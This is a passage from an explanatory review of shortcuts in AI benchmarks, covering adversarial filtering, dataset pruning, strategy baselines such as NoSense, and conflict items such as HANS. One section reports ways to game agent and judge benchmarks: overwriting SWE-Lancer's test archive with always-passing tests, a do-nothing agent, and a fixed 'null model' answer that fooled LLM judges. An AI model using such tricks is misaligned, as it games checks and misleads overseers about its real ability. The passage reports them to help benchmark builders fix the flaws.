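MMStar served as a control. It was built by discarding questions that language models answered without the image and then picking the final set by hand. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, so the two would look about equally sound in an ordinary blind test. Fine-tuning added only 5.4 points on MMStar but 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions.

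These gains don't show which regularities the model learned. To find out, Brown and colleagues also trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on statistics they chose by hand. One simple artifact is that many counting questions have the answer "2". For VSI-Bench's questions about the longest dimension of an object, the forest relied almost entirely on the average size of that kind of object in the training folds. The dishwashers average 90 cm with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so anyone who answers "90" will be close without watching the video. The average is of little use for ceiling lights, which have a mean of 72 cm and a standard deviation of 56 cm. The forest scored 61.4% on the size questions, while a baseline that uses only answer frequencies scored 29.9%. Designers could remove this shortcut by dropping the dishwasher questions or choosing scenes in which sizes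 vary more.

Hand-made statistics can accidentally leak the answers. If the designer uses a held-out question's correct answer to look up a statistic, that statistic gives the random forest information about the answer. Brown and colleagues suggest shuffling the answers in the held-out fold and checking that none of the statistics change.

### SWAG and the first adversarial filter

Once every question has a bias score, designers can delete the questions with the highest scores. Researchers were already using models to revise datasets this way in 2018, when *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues) introduced *adversarial filtering*. SWAG has 113,000 items, each with the start of a video caption and four possible endings. In one item, a woman sits down at a piano on stage, and in the correct ending she sets her fingers on the keys.

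The right endings came from real captions, and a small language model generated 1,023 candidate wrong endings for each caption. A program assigned some of these to each one and then improved the selection in rounds. In each round, it trained a classifier on 80% of the captions to tell real endings from generated ones. In the remaining 20%, it replaced wrong endings that were easy for the classifier to identify with candidates that the classifier scored as more likely to be real. The classifier, or adversary, combined four simple models based on style, such as an ending's length and word choice. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. People then checked the endings. They could answer 88% of the finished items correctly, while the best model of the time got fewer than 60% right.

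BERT soon scored over 86% on SWAG. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *HellaSwag* that BERT still scored 74.8% when they trained and tested it on the endings alone, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words within each ending. Chance is 25%. BERT was mostly recognizing machine-written text. Using BERT as the adversary would not have fixed this, because a filter can only choose among the candidates it has, and all of SWAG's were too easy to tell from human writing. BERT's accuracy on SWAG's generated endings never fell below about 75%, however long the filtering went on. With endings written by OpenAI's first GPT model, it fell below 30%.

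Zellers and colleagues built HellaSwag to replace SWAG. They used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them, and added passages from how-to articles. People scored 95.6% and BERT 47.3%. Other models also did badly, so the filter had not only exploited weaknesses specific to BERT. But HellaSwag, like SWAG, had a shortcut. The small model that Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned could answer most of HellaSwag, and most of its subset GoldenSwag, from the endings alone.

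The objection to adversarial filtering is that it tunes a dataset against one adversary. An item stays in the dataset if that adversary fails on it, but a later model may detect clues in it that the adversary could not.

Zellers and colleagues replied by filtering one version of the dataset with a smaller BERT and testing it with a BERT three times as large, which scored 63%. A stronger model therefore recovers some, but not all, of the lost accuracy. They also argued that benchmarks should evolve along with models. When models solve HellaSwag, researchers should build another dataset in the same format, using the newest models to write the wrong endings and to filter them. They would call the task itself solved only when this becomes impossible.

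Accepting the second reply means losing a valuable measure of progress over several years, because scores on successive editions are not comparable. The recipe also requires a language model that writes endings people recognize as absurd but other models misclassify as correct. Zellers and colleagues acknowledged this requirement, which has probably become harder to meet as language models write more sensible text.

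### AFLite

*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced a lighter method, AFLite, which deletes items instead of replacing wrong answers. WinoGrande is a large collection of problems modelled on the Winograd Schema Challenge and arranged in pairs called twins. In the best-known pair, the trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because "it" is too large in one sentence and too small in the other. Changing "large" to "small" changes what "it" refers to from the trophy to the suitcase.

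AFLite first turns each item into a list of numbers with a language model, here RoBERTa after some training on 6,000 items that the researchers then set aside. The rest is a loop:

1. Train 64 simple linear classifiers, each on a different random 10,000 items.
2. For each item, take the predictions of those classifiers that did not train on it, and compute the share that are right.
3. Delete up to 500 items with the highest shares, provided that the share is at least 0.75.
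4. Repeat with the remaining items until fewer than 500 reach that threshold or too few are left to train on.

The filtering reduced about 47,000 items to 12,282. In one deleted pair, a monkey loved to play with balls but ignored blocks because he found them "exciting" in one version and "dull" in the other. A system can solve both versions by matching the positive word to the thing the monkey loved and the negative word to the thing he ignored. Counting single words would not reveal this artifact, because neither "exciting" nor "dull" favours an answer without the first half of the sentence.

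The loop needs to repeat because deleting items changes which clues work, as happened with the word "no" in the Hard part of SNLI. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta et al., 2020) compared AFLite with a single round of deletion by one model. With the same number of items left, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on SNLI after the single round and 62.6% after AFLite.

Filtering damaged WinoGrande's paired design because AFLite often deleted only one of the twins. A model that favours the trophy in both sentences because of a word association gets one twin right and the other wrong, but this safeguard is lost when only one twin remains. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of items have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) gives slightly more than half.

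### Why random removal is the control

A model may do worse on a filtered dataset simply because the dataset is smaller. A model trained on it has less to learn from, and scores on a small test set vary more by chance. Researchers can check this by deleting the same number of items at random and comparing the scores. Le Bras and colleagues did this with SNLI, which AFLite cut from 550,000 training items to 92,000. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

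| | Full SNLI | Random subset of equal size | After AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, whole items | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

Having less data accounts for about 4 of the 30 points that RoBERTa lost. The other 26 depend on which items AFLite deleted.

However, random removal does not control for difficulty. AFLite's classifiers work from a representation of the whole item, so they may get an item right because it is easy rather than because of an artifact. People's accuracy also fell by about 10 points, and Le Bras and colleagues accept that their method may delete genuinely easy examples.

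"Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases" has better evidence that AFLite removes shortcuts. It trains RoBERTa on a more mildly filtered SNLI, with two thirds of the training data removed, and tests it on HANS, a separate dataset whose items mislead systems that rely on shared words. In one group of these items, the hypothesis repeats a stretch of the premise but does not follow from it. RoBERTa got 46.3% of this group right after training on the filtered data, compared with 19.6% after training on a random subset of the same size and 28.2% after training on the full SNLI.

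### Pruning VSI-Bench

Brown and colleagues adapt AFLite's loop to the scores from their stress test and call the result Iterative Bias Pruning. The designer sets a batch size and a limit on the number of deletions. The program deletes the batch of questions with the highest scores, runs the stress test again on the rest, and continues until it reaches the limit or no remaining score exceeds a threshold. The baseline never receives the image or video, so the program can't delete a question merely because the picture is easy to interpret.

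To judge the outcome, they look at a model's blind score and at its *vision-blind gap*, the score with the images or video minus the score without them. If pruning works, the gap should widen. On MMMU, where the stress test had found little to remove, they deleted 100 questions, and one model's gap rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points. That increase could be due to chance, because the gap ranged from 4.6 to 8.8 points across 1,000 random deletions of the same size.

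Brown and colleagues made the pruned benchmark they released, VSI-Bench-Debiased, with separate filters for each type of question rather than with this loop. One filter, for example, deletes size questions whose answer is close to the average for that kind of object. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%. They then tested LLaVA-Video-7B, the video model they had fine-tuned on questions from the same templates. Its blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with the video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap between the two scores widened from 12.4 to 16.7, whereas removing a random 54% of the questions left it at 12.4 on average. For Cambrian-S, a model specialized in spatial reasoning, the gap widened from 19.2 to 26.0, compared with 19.4 after random removal. Five other models had lower blind scores to begin with, and their gaps changed by between −0.5 and +2.2 points.

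The automated loop did less well. When it removed the same share of questions, working within each question type, LLaVA-Video's gap was 14.1 to 14.7. A version that deleted only 19.5% of the questions left a gap of 12.4, although the average bias score of the remaining questions had fallen. Deleting the questions with the highest bias scores always lowers the average, so a lower average doesn't show that the pruning worked.

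A wider gap also needs some caution, because deleting questions that a model answers fully correctly without the video widens the gap even if the blind answers were lucky guesses. Such questions contribute zero or less to the gap, since the video cannot improve on a perfect answer. Brown and colleagues limited the role of luck by using answer statistics, not LLaVA-Video's answers, to select questions. Their result is good evidence that the filters found questions with a working shortcut, but weaker evidence that the remaining questions require vision.

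The pruned benchmark also tests a different mix of skills. The filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction, but only 2.3% of the easy ones. The easy questions rose from 4% of the benchmark to 9%, and the medium ones fell from 7% to 2%. This shift alone could change a model's score by several points, so Brown and colleagues do not offer VSI-Bench-Debiased as a replacement for the original.

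### Different baselines delete different questions

The objection about a single adversary also applies to pruning. On VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues compared 200 questions selected for deletion using the language model's scores with 1,000 selected using the random forest's. The two sets shared 68 questions, compared with about 39 expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may come from ranking the language model's questions by gain and the forest's by bias score. But switching the language model from Qwen2-7B to LLaMA-3-8B also replaced about 40% of the 1,000 highest-ranked questions. Brown and colleagues conclude that there is "no single correct pruned set".

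Filtering a dataset with one model also makes it harder for others. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with ESIM, a much weaker model than RoBERTa, RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 13.7 points, less than half the drop from filtering with RoBERTa itself. Weak and strong models evidently use some of the same shortcuts, and strong models use additional ones. A low score after filtering is therefore most convincing when it comes from a model that was not used for filtering.

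### Repairs that introduce new flaws

Deleting items or rewriting options can also damage a benchmark in ways that no shortcut test would detect. Balepur and colleagues used *BenchMarker* to compare two well-known benchmarks with their repaired versions. The tool checks for contamination and shortcuts, and also uses a language model to judge each item against 19 rules for writing exam questions. For example, an item must have only one right answer, plausible distractors, and options that all fit the question grammatically.

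GoldenSwag improved on HellaSwag in the ways its makers intended. The share of items with more than one correct answer fell from 18% to 4%, and the share with options of noticeably different lengths fell from 52% to 43%. But the share with mismatched grammar rose from 68% to 79%. Balepur and colleagues suspect that the automated filtering caused this increase.

MMLU-Pro was meant to be harder than MMLU and includes additional model-written distractors. Ten models averaged 63% accuracy on it, compared with 79% on MMLU. However, the share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with a "wrong" option that is correct rose from 10% to 22%. In one item about the change in an element's atomic number, the right answer is "zero" and one of the new distractors is "does not change". Some of the added difficulty is therefore spurious, because a model can understand the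 physics and still be marked wrong.

Asking a language model to repair the items did not solve the problem. Balepur and colleagues gave three models questions from TruthfulQA and a list of each question's writing errors. The share of questions with at least two errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions had a new error.

All these percentages depend on the judges. The best single judge agreed with human annotators on 82% of the writing-error labels, while a judge that never reported an error would have agreed on 74%. The smaller changes may therefore be noise. Anyone can verify the overlap between "zero" and "does not change" without a judge by reading the item.

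Balepur and colleagues recommend treating repair as a cycle, in which designers check for every kind of flaw after each change. Brown and colleagues treat a high bias score as a reason to review a question. The designer can then delete it, rewrite it, even out the distribution of answers, or accept the shortcut if the question is worth keeping. They say that any pruned benchmark should go through the stress test again before its release, because pruning can skew the remaining answers in a new way. They have not yet repeated the test for VSI-Bench-Debiased.

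## Baselines that carry out one suspected strategy

Some shortcuts, such as checking whether an SNLI hypothesis consists entirely of words from its premise, require the whole item. Hiding part of each item cannot expose them, so researchers test for them with a strategy baseline.

### Designing the baseline

Designing such a baseline starts with a guess about how a system could get the answers without the tested ability. The guess has to be specific enough to program. "Answer a *when* question with a date" takes a few lines of code, whereas "models rely on superficial cues" is too vague. Good guesses often come from studying how the benchmark's designers made the items.

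The researchers then build the simplest system that carries out the strategy, because each extra component is another possible reason for a high score. The system must also lack the tested ability. It is safer to build this limit into the system, for example by making it process each paragraph separately, than to rely on instructions. A large language model told to look only at the dates may still use the rest of the passage.

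In other respects, the baseline should have the same access as the systems the benchmark is meant to rank. It should get the same input and get the question when they do. If it gets anything more, its score may come from the extra information.

Finally, the researchers change one part of the baseline at a time and measure the score again. A large drop shows that the strategy depends on that part. If the score barely changes, the original result did not depend on a lucky choice for that part.

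### NoSense and VSI-Super-Recall

*Cambrian-S* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark meant to test what it calls spatial supersensing, the ability to build a model of the surrounding 3D world from continuous video and predict what comes next. For each item in one part of the benchmark, VSI-Super-Recall, annotators used an image-editing model to add an out-of-place object, such as a teddy bear, to four frames of a video tour of an indoor space. They then joined this video to other room tours, for a total length of 10 minutes to four hours. The system must choose, from four options, the order in which the object appeared in four places, such as a bed, a bathtub, a sink and the floor. Yang and colleagues wrote that their benchmark exposes "the need for true spatial reasoning".

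Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing*, tested a much simpler strategy: find the four frames with the bear and recognize what else is in them. Their baseline, NoSense, uses SigLIP 2, a model that turns images and texts into vectors in such a way that a picture and a fitting description get similar vectors. It works in four steps:

1. Take one frame per second and turn each frame *t* into a vector *F_t*, without using any other frame.
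2. Turn the name of the object into a vector *O* and compute how similar each frame is to it, *s_t* = *F_t* · *O*. Keep the four frames with the highest similarity, in the order in which they appeared.
3. For each place *i*, turn a description of the object in that place into a vector *A_i*. Compute the similarity *r_{u,i}* between each kept frame *u* and each description.
4. For each answer option, combine the four similarities that go with its order, and choose the option with the highest total.

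For the option "bed, bathtub, sink, floor", the last step combines the first frame's similarity to "bed", the second frame's similarity to "bathtub", and so on. NoSense chooses among four options rather than all 24 possible orders, so it can score a frame wrongly and still choose correctly.

NoSense has no language model or representation of 3D space, and it cannot track objects between frames. It keeps no information about time except the order of the four frames. The table compares its accuracy in per cent with that of Cambrian-S, the video model that Yang and colleagues trained. Chance accuracy is 25%.

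| System | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian-S | 45.0 | 41.7 | 40.0 |
| NoSense | 98.3 | 98.3 | 96.7 |
| NoSense, one plain text template | 98.3 | 98.3 | 93.3 |
| NoSense, whole question as the search text | 90.0 | 81.7 | 75.0 |

NoSense still scored about 95% on the two-hour and four-hour videos. The accuracies in the table are all multiples of 1/60, which suggests that each length has 60 questions and that a score of 98.3% means one mistake.

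The last two rows vary parts of the baseline. NoSense normally averages over several phrasings of each description, and replacing these with one template lowered the score by at most 3.4 points, or about two questions. Searching with the whole question instead of the object's name lowered the score more, especially in longer videos. This is probably because the question also mentions other things, so more frames without the bear resemble it, and a longer video has more such frames. Even this version beat Cambrian-S by at least 35 points. Udandarao and colleagues also tried smaller and older image models, and NoSense remained well ahead of Cambrian-S with each of them. The result therefore does not depend on careful wording or on one image model.

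### Why the designers' baselines missed the shortcut

Yang and colleagues had looked for shortcuts by giving Cambrian-1, an earlier model trained on images but not on video, four kinds of input: 32 frames, only the middle frame, captions of the 32 frames, or no visual input. They found that systems could solve much of several older video benchmarks from captions. Some of these researchers also helped write the paper on the Test-set Stress-Test.

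None of these baselines could have found the shortcut in VSI-Super-Recall. A blind model doesn't see the video, and a model that sees only one frame cannot put four frames in order. Captions could work in principle, as Udandarao and colleagues point out, but not with only 32 of them. In a four-hour video, 32 evenly spaced frames are seven and a half minutes apart and will almost always miss the bear. Yang and colleagues also tested existing methods for long videos, but these have general-purpose memories and do not search for the object in the question. The designers chose baselines that expose common flaws in video benchmarks, whereas NoSense came from examining how VSI-Super-Recall was made.

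### The designers' reply

Udandarao and colleagues sent their findings to the Cambrian-S team before publication and included the team's reply, dated 20 November 2025, as an appendix. The team calls the experiments sound but disagrees that they make VSI-Super-Recall unsuitable for testing supersensing. It compares the task to "needle in a haystack" tests, which ask a language model to find a random string hidden in a long document. The team argues that these tests are informative about a model's attention over long inputs, even though a text editor's search function would get a perfect score. It says its goal was to build a general multimodal model with a long memory rather than a search tool.

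The analogy is fair, but it weakens the original claim. A needle test measures memory and retrieval, so a general model that passed VSI-Super-Recall would show those abilities but not necessarily spatial reasoning.

In their reply, the designers also say they had assumed that a system would not know the question while watching the video, although they admit that their paper did not make this clear. NoSense, however, uses the question to decide which frames to keep. Udandarao and colleagues consider this legitimate because Cambrian-S's own procedure for the task also uses the question to retrieve frames.

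Enforcing the designers' rule would not remove the shortcut, because a version of NoSense could store one vector per sampled frame and search them all when the question arrives. A four-hour video has only 14,400 sampled frames, and the search would select the same four. To exclude this strategy, the benchmark would also have to limit how much a system may store.

### The same rooms again

Udandarao and colleagues think it plausible that Cambrian-S relies on similar retrieval, but NoSense's score is evidence only about the benchmark. They therefore tested Cambrian-S directly on the other part of the benchmark, VSI-Super-Count.

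In VSI-Super-Count, a model must count the objects of one kind, such as chairs, in a long video made by joining several room tours. Each object counts once, even if it appears again. For this task, Cambrian-S predicts the next frame and treats a large prediction error, or "surprise", as a sign that a new scene has begun. It counts the objects in each scene, clears its memory after each one, and combines the counts. This method works if the video never returns to a room, which is true of every video in VSI-Super-Count.

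Two hypotheses could explain Cambrian-S's score on the 10-minute videos. It may keep track of which objects it has already counted, or it may add up the counts from successive scenes. To decide between them, Udandarao and colleagues joined each video to copies of itself. The right answer stays the same because no new objects appear. A system that recognizes the rooms should therefore give the same number, while one that adds up scenes should give a larger number with each copy.

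The predicted counts grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. Cambrian-S's score, which gives partial credit for counts close to the right one, fell from 42.0% on the original videos to 3.6% with two added copies and to 0% with five. Added length does not explain this, because the score did not drop like this on original videos of the same length. The abrupt cuts between copies are not a new difficulty either, since the original videos also consist of clips joined together.

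This is strong evidence that Cambrian-S's counting method adds up scenes, but it concerns one method on one benchmark. The Cambrian-S team accepts the result as a known limitation of that method. The team deliberately left out repeated scenes because they make a strong general solution much harder to find, and it now thinks the next version should probably include them. Udandarao and colleagues recommend building such checks into benchmarks from the start, for example by returning to a room after a long delay or changing the playback speed. They have not built a replacement benchmark.

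### Reading each paragraph alone

NoSense processes frames separately, and an earlier baseline processed paragraphs separately. That baseline was tested on HotpotQA, a 2018 dataset whose questions people wrote to require combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs, a task called multi-hop reasoning. Each question comes with those two paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones. One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a certain Congolese reserve protects. The intended solution is to learn from one paragraph that the animal is the bonobo and from the other that it was once called the pygmy chimpanzee.

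Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a baseline that cannot combine paragraphs. They trained BERT to read the question with one paragraph at a time and give an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. The baseline takes its answer from whichever of the ten paragraphs has the lowest no-answer score. It reached an F1 score of 67.1%, compared with 69.8% for the best published system. In the bonobo example, only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so the question about the reserve is unnecessary.

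People could use the shortcut too. Graduate students answered 200 questions of the bonobo type, in which one paragraph leads to a second that contains the answer. A group given all ten paragraphs scored 87.4%, and another group that did not get the first of these two still scored 82.1%.

To find the causes, Min and colleagues read 100 of these questions. Only 27 required both paragraphs. In 35, the irrelevant paragraphs were too weak, usually because only one paragraph mentioned the kind of thing the question asked for. In another 26, part of the question was redundant. For example, one question described the founder of Kaiser Ventures as the father of modern American shipbuilding, but the company has only one founder, so the description was unnecessary. Eight were not multi-hop questions, and the remaining four had faulty answers.

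The baseline's score on shortened questions also suggests that it matches by type. When Min and colleagues kept only the question word and the four words or punctuation marks after it, the F1 score fell by just 15 points, to 52.1%. But on questions that compare two things, such as which of two writers was born first, the baseline scored close to chance unless one paragraph was enough to answer the question.

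Min and colleagues then tried to repair the dataset by choosing irrelevant paragraphs that the baseline mistook for relevant ones. The baseline's score dropped from 67.1% to 46.8%, but recovered to 60.1% after retraining on paragraphs chosen in the same way. The new paragraphs had mostly disrupted what this one model had learned, without making the second paragraph necessary.

These results concern an old model and an old dataset. *MuSiQue* (2021) built its dataset differently, by chaining single-hop questions so that the answer to one appears in the next, and selecting combinations that require connected reasoning. Researchers still use this dataset. For example, *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) evaluates models on 2,417 of its questions, which have two to four steps.

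### Always naming the last step

Some strategy baselines do not use the content of an item. An AI agent works through a task in steps, such as looking up a booking and then changing it. When a run fails, developers want to know where it went wrong, so some benchmarks test whether a system can identify the decisive step from the record of the run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested rules that use only the number of steps in a run. Each rule always picks the same position, either the first, middle or last step.

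The runs came from τ-bench, in which an agent uses database tools to serve a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. The table shows how often each method identified the labelled step, as a percentage. The activation method reads the agent's internal state at every step and picks the step that differs most from those in successful runs.

| Failed runs | Random step | Always the last step | Activation method |
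|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, shop (110 runs) | 31 | 96 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, airline (34 runs) | 50 | 88 | 53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, airline (39 runs) | 14 | 67 | 31 |

In 14 of the 34 runs in the second row, the agent took only one step, so every method is trivially right. But the last-step rule also gets about 16 of the other 20 right.

It succeeds mainly because of how Naagarajan and Streif labelled the runs. In τ-bench, a run succeeds if it leaves the database in the right state. The researchers replay a failed run and check, at each point, whether the correct actions could still produce that state. The decisive step is the change after which they no longer could. Most failing agents make no such change. They stop while the goal is still within reach, often by handing the customer over to a human. These runs still need a decisive step, so by convention the researchers choose the point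 at which the agent gave up, which is at or near the end of the run.

In a larger set of 596 failures by the 8B model, the replay found a truly decisive step in only 66 (11%). The share was 36% for the airline and 2% for the shop, where the last-step rule does best. When the researchers kept only failures with a replay-confirmed decisive step, the best position rule scored 44.2%, compared with 42.5% for a random step, which scores high because many runs are short. Only 38 failures qualified, and the rule's 95% interval runs from 29% to 61%, so a moderate advantage is possible. Still, the rule's accuracy of up to 96% clearly comes from the labelling convention and not from how agents fail.

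The convention also lowers the scores of some capable systems. GPT-4o tended to pick an early root cause, naming one of the first two steps in 18 of the 32 longer runs of the 70B agent. Naagarajan and Streif tested the effect of the definition with another language model, Mistral Small. When they told it to name the point of giving up if the agent had simply stopped, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on the 8B airline runs and from 5% to 31% on the 70B runs. Much of its error came from using a different definition of "decisive", but it still scored below the last-step rule on both sets.

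Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting how much a method *f* gains over the best position rule:

$$L(f) = \text{Acc}(f) - A_{\text{pos}}$$

Choosing the best rule on the same runs used to test it would slightly overstate its accuracy. To avoid this, they also choose the rule on a random half of the runs, measure its accuracy on the other half, and average over many such splits. For the activation method on the shop runs, *L* is about −85 points. A negative value means that a method has shown no skill beyond position, though it may still use the content of the runs.

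Some results remain after the correction. In ProcessBench, a model must find the first wrong step in a solution to a mathematics problem, and the position rules do little better than chance. On the grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-7B found the wrong step 52.0% of the time, 32.7 points more than the best rule.

The result also depends on which rules one tries, since a published method that beats several simple rules may still lose to one that nobody has tried. Who&When is a benchmark of failures by groups of agents. On the part that its makers generated automatically, their best method scored 25.4%. Always naming the first step scored 15.9%, though the difference could be due to chance, and always naming the second step scored 26.0%. RAFFLES, a later system, scored 51.6%, well ahead of either rule.

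Simple counts also help to detect failure. In the larger set of τ-bench runs, a randomly chosen failed run had more steps than a randomly chosen successful one about 72% of the time. The activation method ranked the failed run as more suspicious in 79% of such pairs, which is about 7 percentage points better than counting steps and 29 points better than chance.

### Doing nothing, and always giving the same answer

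τ-bench also rewards an agent that never starts. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible. A customer might ask to change a ticket that the airline's rules do not allow anyone to change. The agent should look up the rules and refuse, and the benchmark counts the task as solved if the database has not changed. An agent that returns an empty response leaves the database unchanged too.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that this do-nothing agent passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o had solved 35%. Only 6% of the shop tasks are impossible, so doing nothing passes a much smaller share of them. Listing the results separately for possible and impossible tasks would make the flaw obvious, because the do-nothing agent would pass all of the impossible tasks and none of the possible ones.

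Zhu and colleagues describe other trivial strategies that work on agent benchmarks:

- Some τ-bench tasks require the agent to tell the customer a piece of text from the database, and the grader only checks that the text occurs in the reply. An agent that prints the whole database passes them. They make up 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the shop tasks.
- WebArena, a test of using websites, includes tasks whose right answer is "N/A". A language model grades them and accepts an empty reply.
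- In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, the tests that decide whether the code works are in a password-protected archive that the agent can overwrite without the password. An agent that replaces them with a test that always passes would score 100% without solving anything.

In the last case the agent tampers with the grading, which goes beyond exploiting a regularity in the tasks. The do-nothing agent breaks no rule and needs no knowledge of the benchmark, so it is an easy check to run first. Zhu and colleagues' checklist for benchmark developers includes reporting the scores of trivial agents.

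A system can also give the same answer to everything when a language model grades free-form answers. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) calls such a system a null model. Its fixed response was unrelated to the instructions, yet it achieved a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The AlpacaEval figure includes a correction for length, since longer answers tend to win. Unlike the do-nothing agent's empty reply, the null model's response was a deliberate attempt to cheat. The scores therefore show that someone could fool the judges used in 2024, but they do not show how much ordinary models had gained from the same weakness.

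## Test items on which the shortcut and the intended solution disagree

To find out whether a model uses a shortcut, researchers test it on *conflict items*, for which the shortcut and the intended solution give different answers. For example, Udandarao and colleagues made such items by joining room tours to copies of the same tours.

### Why ordinary items cannot decide

Suppose a model would get 95% of a benchmark's items right whether it used the intended solution or a shortcut. The weight of one answer as evidence between these two hypotheses is its *likelihood ratio*, the probability of that answer if the model uses the intended solution divided by its probability if the model uses the shortcut. This ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1 for a right answer and 0.05/0.05 = 1 for a wrong one. The ratios of independent items multiply, so after 10,000 items the ratio is still 1 and the results favor neither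 hypothesis.

On conflict items, a model using the intended solution should still get 95% right, but one using the shortcut should get only 5%. Each right answer now multiplies the odds in favour of the intended solution by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and each wrong answer divides them by 19. Three right answers in a row multiply the odds by almost 7,000.

Real models seldom match either prediction. The likelihood ratio only compares how well the two hypotheses fit, so even a huge ratio doesn't show that the favored one fits well. If a model gets 70 of 100 conflict items right, it has 40 more right answers than wrong ones, and the ratio is 19⁴⁰ in favor of the intended solution. But that hypothesis predicts about 95 right answers, give or take a few, and 70 is far outside that range.

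A natural next guess is that the model mixes the two methods. If a share *w* of its answers comes from the intended solution and the rest from the shortcut, then

$$0.95\,w + 0.05\,(1-w) = 0.70, \qquad w = \frac{0.65}{0.90} \approx 0.72$$

On this hypothesis, about 72% of the model's answers come from the intended solution. A third hypothesis also predicts a score of 70%. The model may attempt the intended solution every time but get 30% of conflict items wrong because they are so unusual.

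To distinguish the mixture from the error-prone reasoner, the researcher can add control items that are equally unusual but on which the shortcut gives the right answer. The mixture should score 95% on these and the error-prone reasoner 70%. If the original items have more than two options, the wrong answers on them also help distinguish the two. With four options, about 28 of the mixture's 30 wrong answers should match the shortcut's, assuming the intended solution's own errors fall evenly on the three wrong options. A reasoner whose errors are all spread evenly would give the shortcut's answer only about 10 times.

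### HANS

The best-known conflict items in natural language inference are in HANS, the dataset that Le Bras and colleagues used to check their filter. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built it to test for three shortcuts, which they call syntactic heuristics:

- *Lexical overlap*: assume that a premise entails any hypothesis that uses only its words. This wrongly derives "The lawyer called the judge" from "The judge called the lawyer".
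- *Subsequence*: assume that a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words. This wrongly derives "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced".
- *Constituent*: assume that a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. This wrongly derives "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

MultiNLI's training data gave reason to suspect these three heuristics. For example, 2,158 items support the overlap heuristic and only 261 contradict it. In about half of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could keep the heuristic and handle these items with a separate rule about negation.

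For each heuristic, the researchers wrote five sentence templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it fails. They generated 1,000 items from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose the vocabulary to avoid absurd hypotheses, such as "The book read the student", which a model could reject for their implausibility alone. They also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training data in each construction the templates need, so a model could not fail just because that data had no examples of "believed" followed by a clause.

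They trained four models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, which has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so chance accuracy is 50%. The table shows each model's accuracy in per cent. DA ignores word order, ESIM processes the words in sequence, and SPINN uses a grammatical analysis of each sentence.

| Model | MultiNLI | Overlap right | Subsequence right | Constituent right | Overlap wrong | Subsequence wrong | Constituent wrong |
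|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

Random guessing can't explain these scores, since it would give about 50% in every HANS column. The scores could also come from a model that answers "entailment" to any sentence pair that looks strange. HANS alone can't rule this out, because all its hypotheses reuse the premise's words, so it has no strange pairs without overlap. BERT's results on individual templates are evidence against this explanation for BERT, because a model that gave every strange pair the same answer would not vary so much between templates. BERT was right on 0% of the items that swap subject and object, but on 39% of items like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists", which does not entail "The presidents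 saw the tourists".

The items are also hard for people. Crowdworkers averaged 76% accuracy, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded more than half of them for failing simple check questions. Three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers were about equally accurate on entailed and non-entailed items (75% and 77%), so difficulty alone need not produce such lopsided errors.

The researchers then added 30,000 new items from the same templates to the training data, and BERT scored 100% in all six HANS columns. BERT could therefore learn the distinctions, but MultiNLI had rarely required them. When the researchers left some templates out of the added data, the results were mixed. On one withheld kind of non-entailed item, BERT's accuracy rose from 18% to 84%. On a withheld kind of entailed item, in which the hypothesis restates a passive premise in the active voice, it fell from 100% to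 0%. The added data contained many non-entailed items with passive premises, and BERT had probably learned another shortcut from them, which was to answer "non-entailment" whenever the premise was passive.

In experiments by Le Bras and colleagues, the later and stronger RoBERTa scored higher than BERT on such non-entailed items but still below chance. The comparison is loose because the training data differed.

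### The same problem in animal experiments

Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of animals, face this difficulty in experiments on *transitive inference*, which means inferring "A beats C" from "A beats B" and "B beats C". An experimenter shows an animal pairs of pictures from a series A, B, C, D, E and rewards it for picking the earlier one: A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over E. The experimenter then shows it two pictures that it has never seen together.

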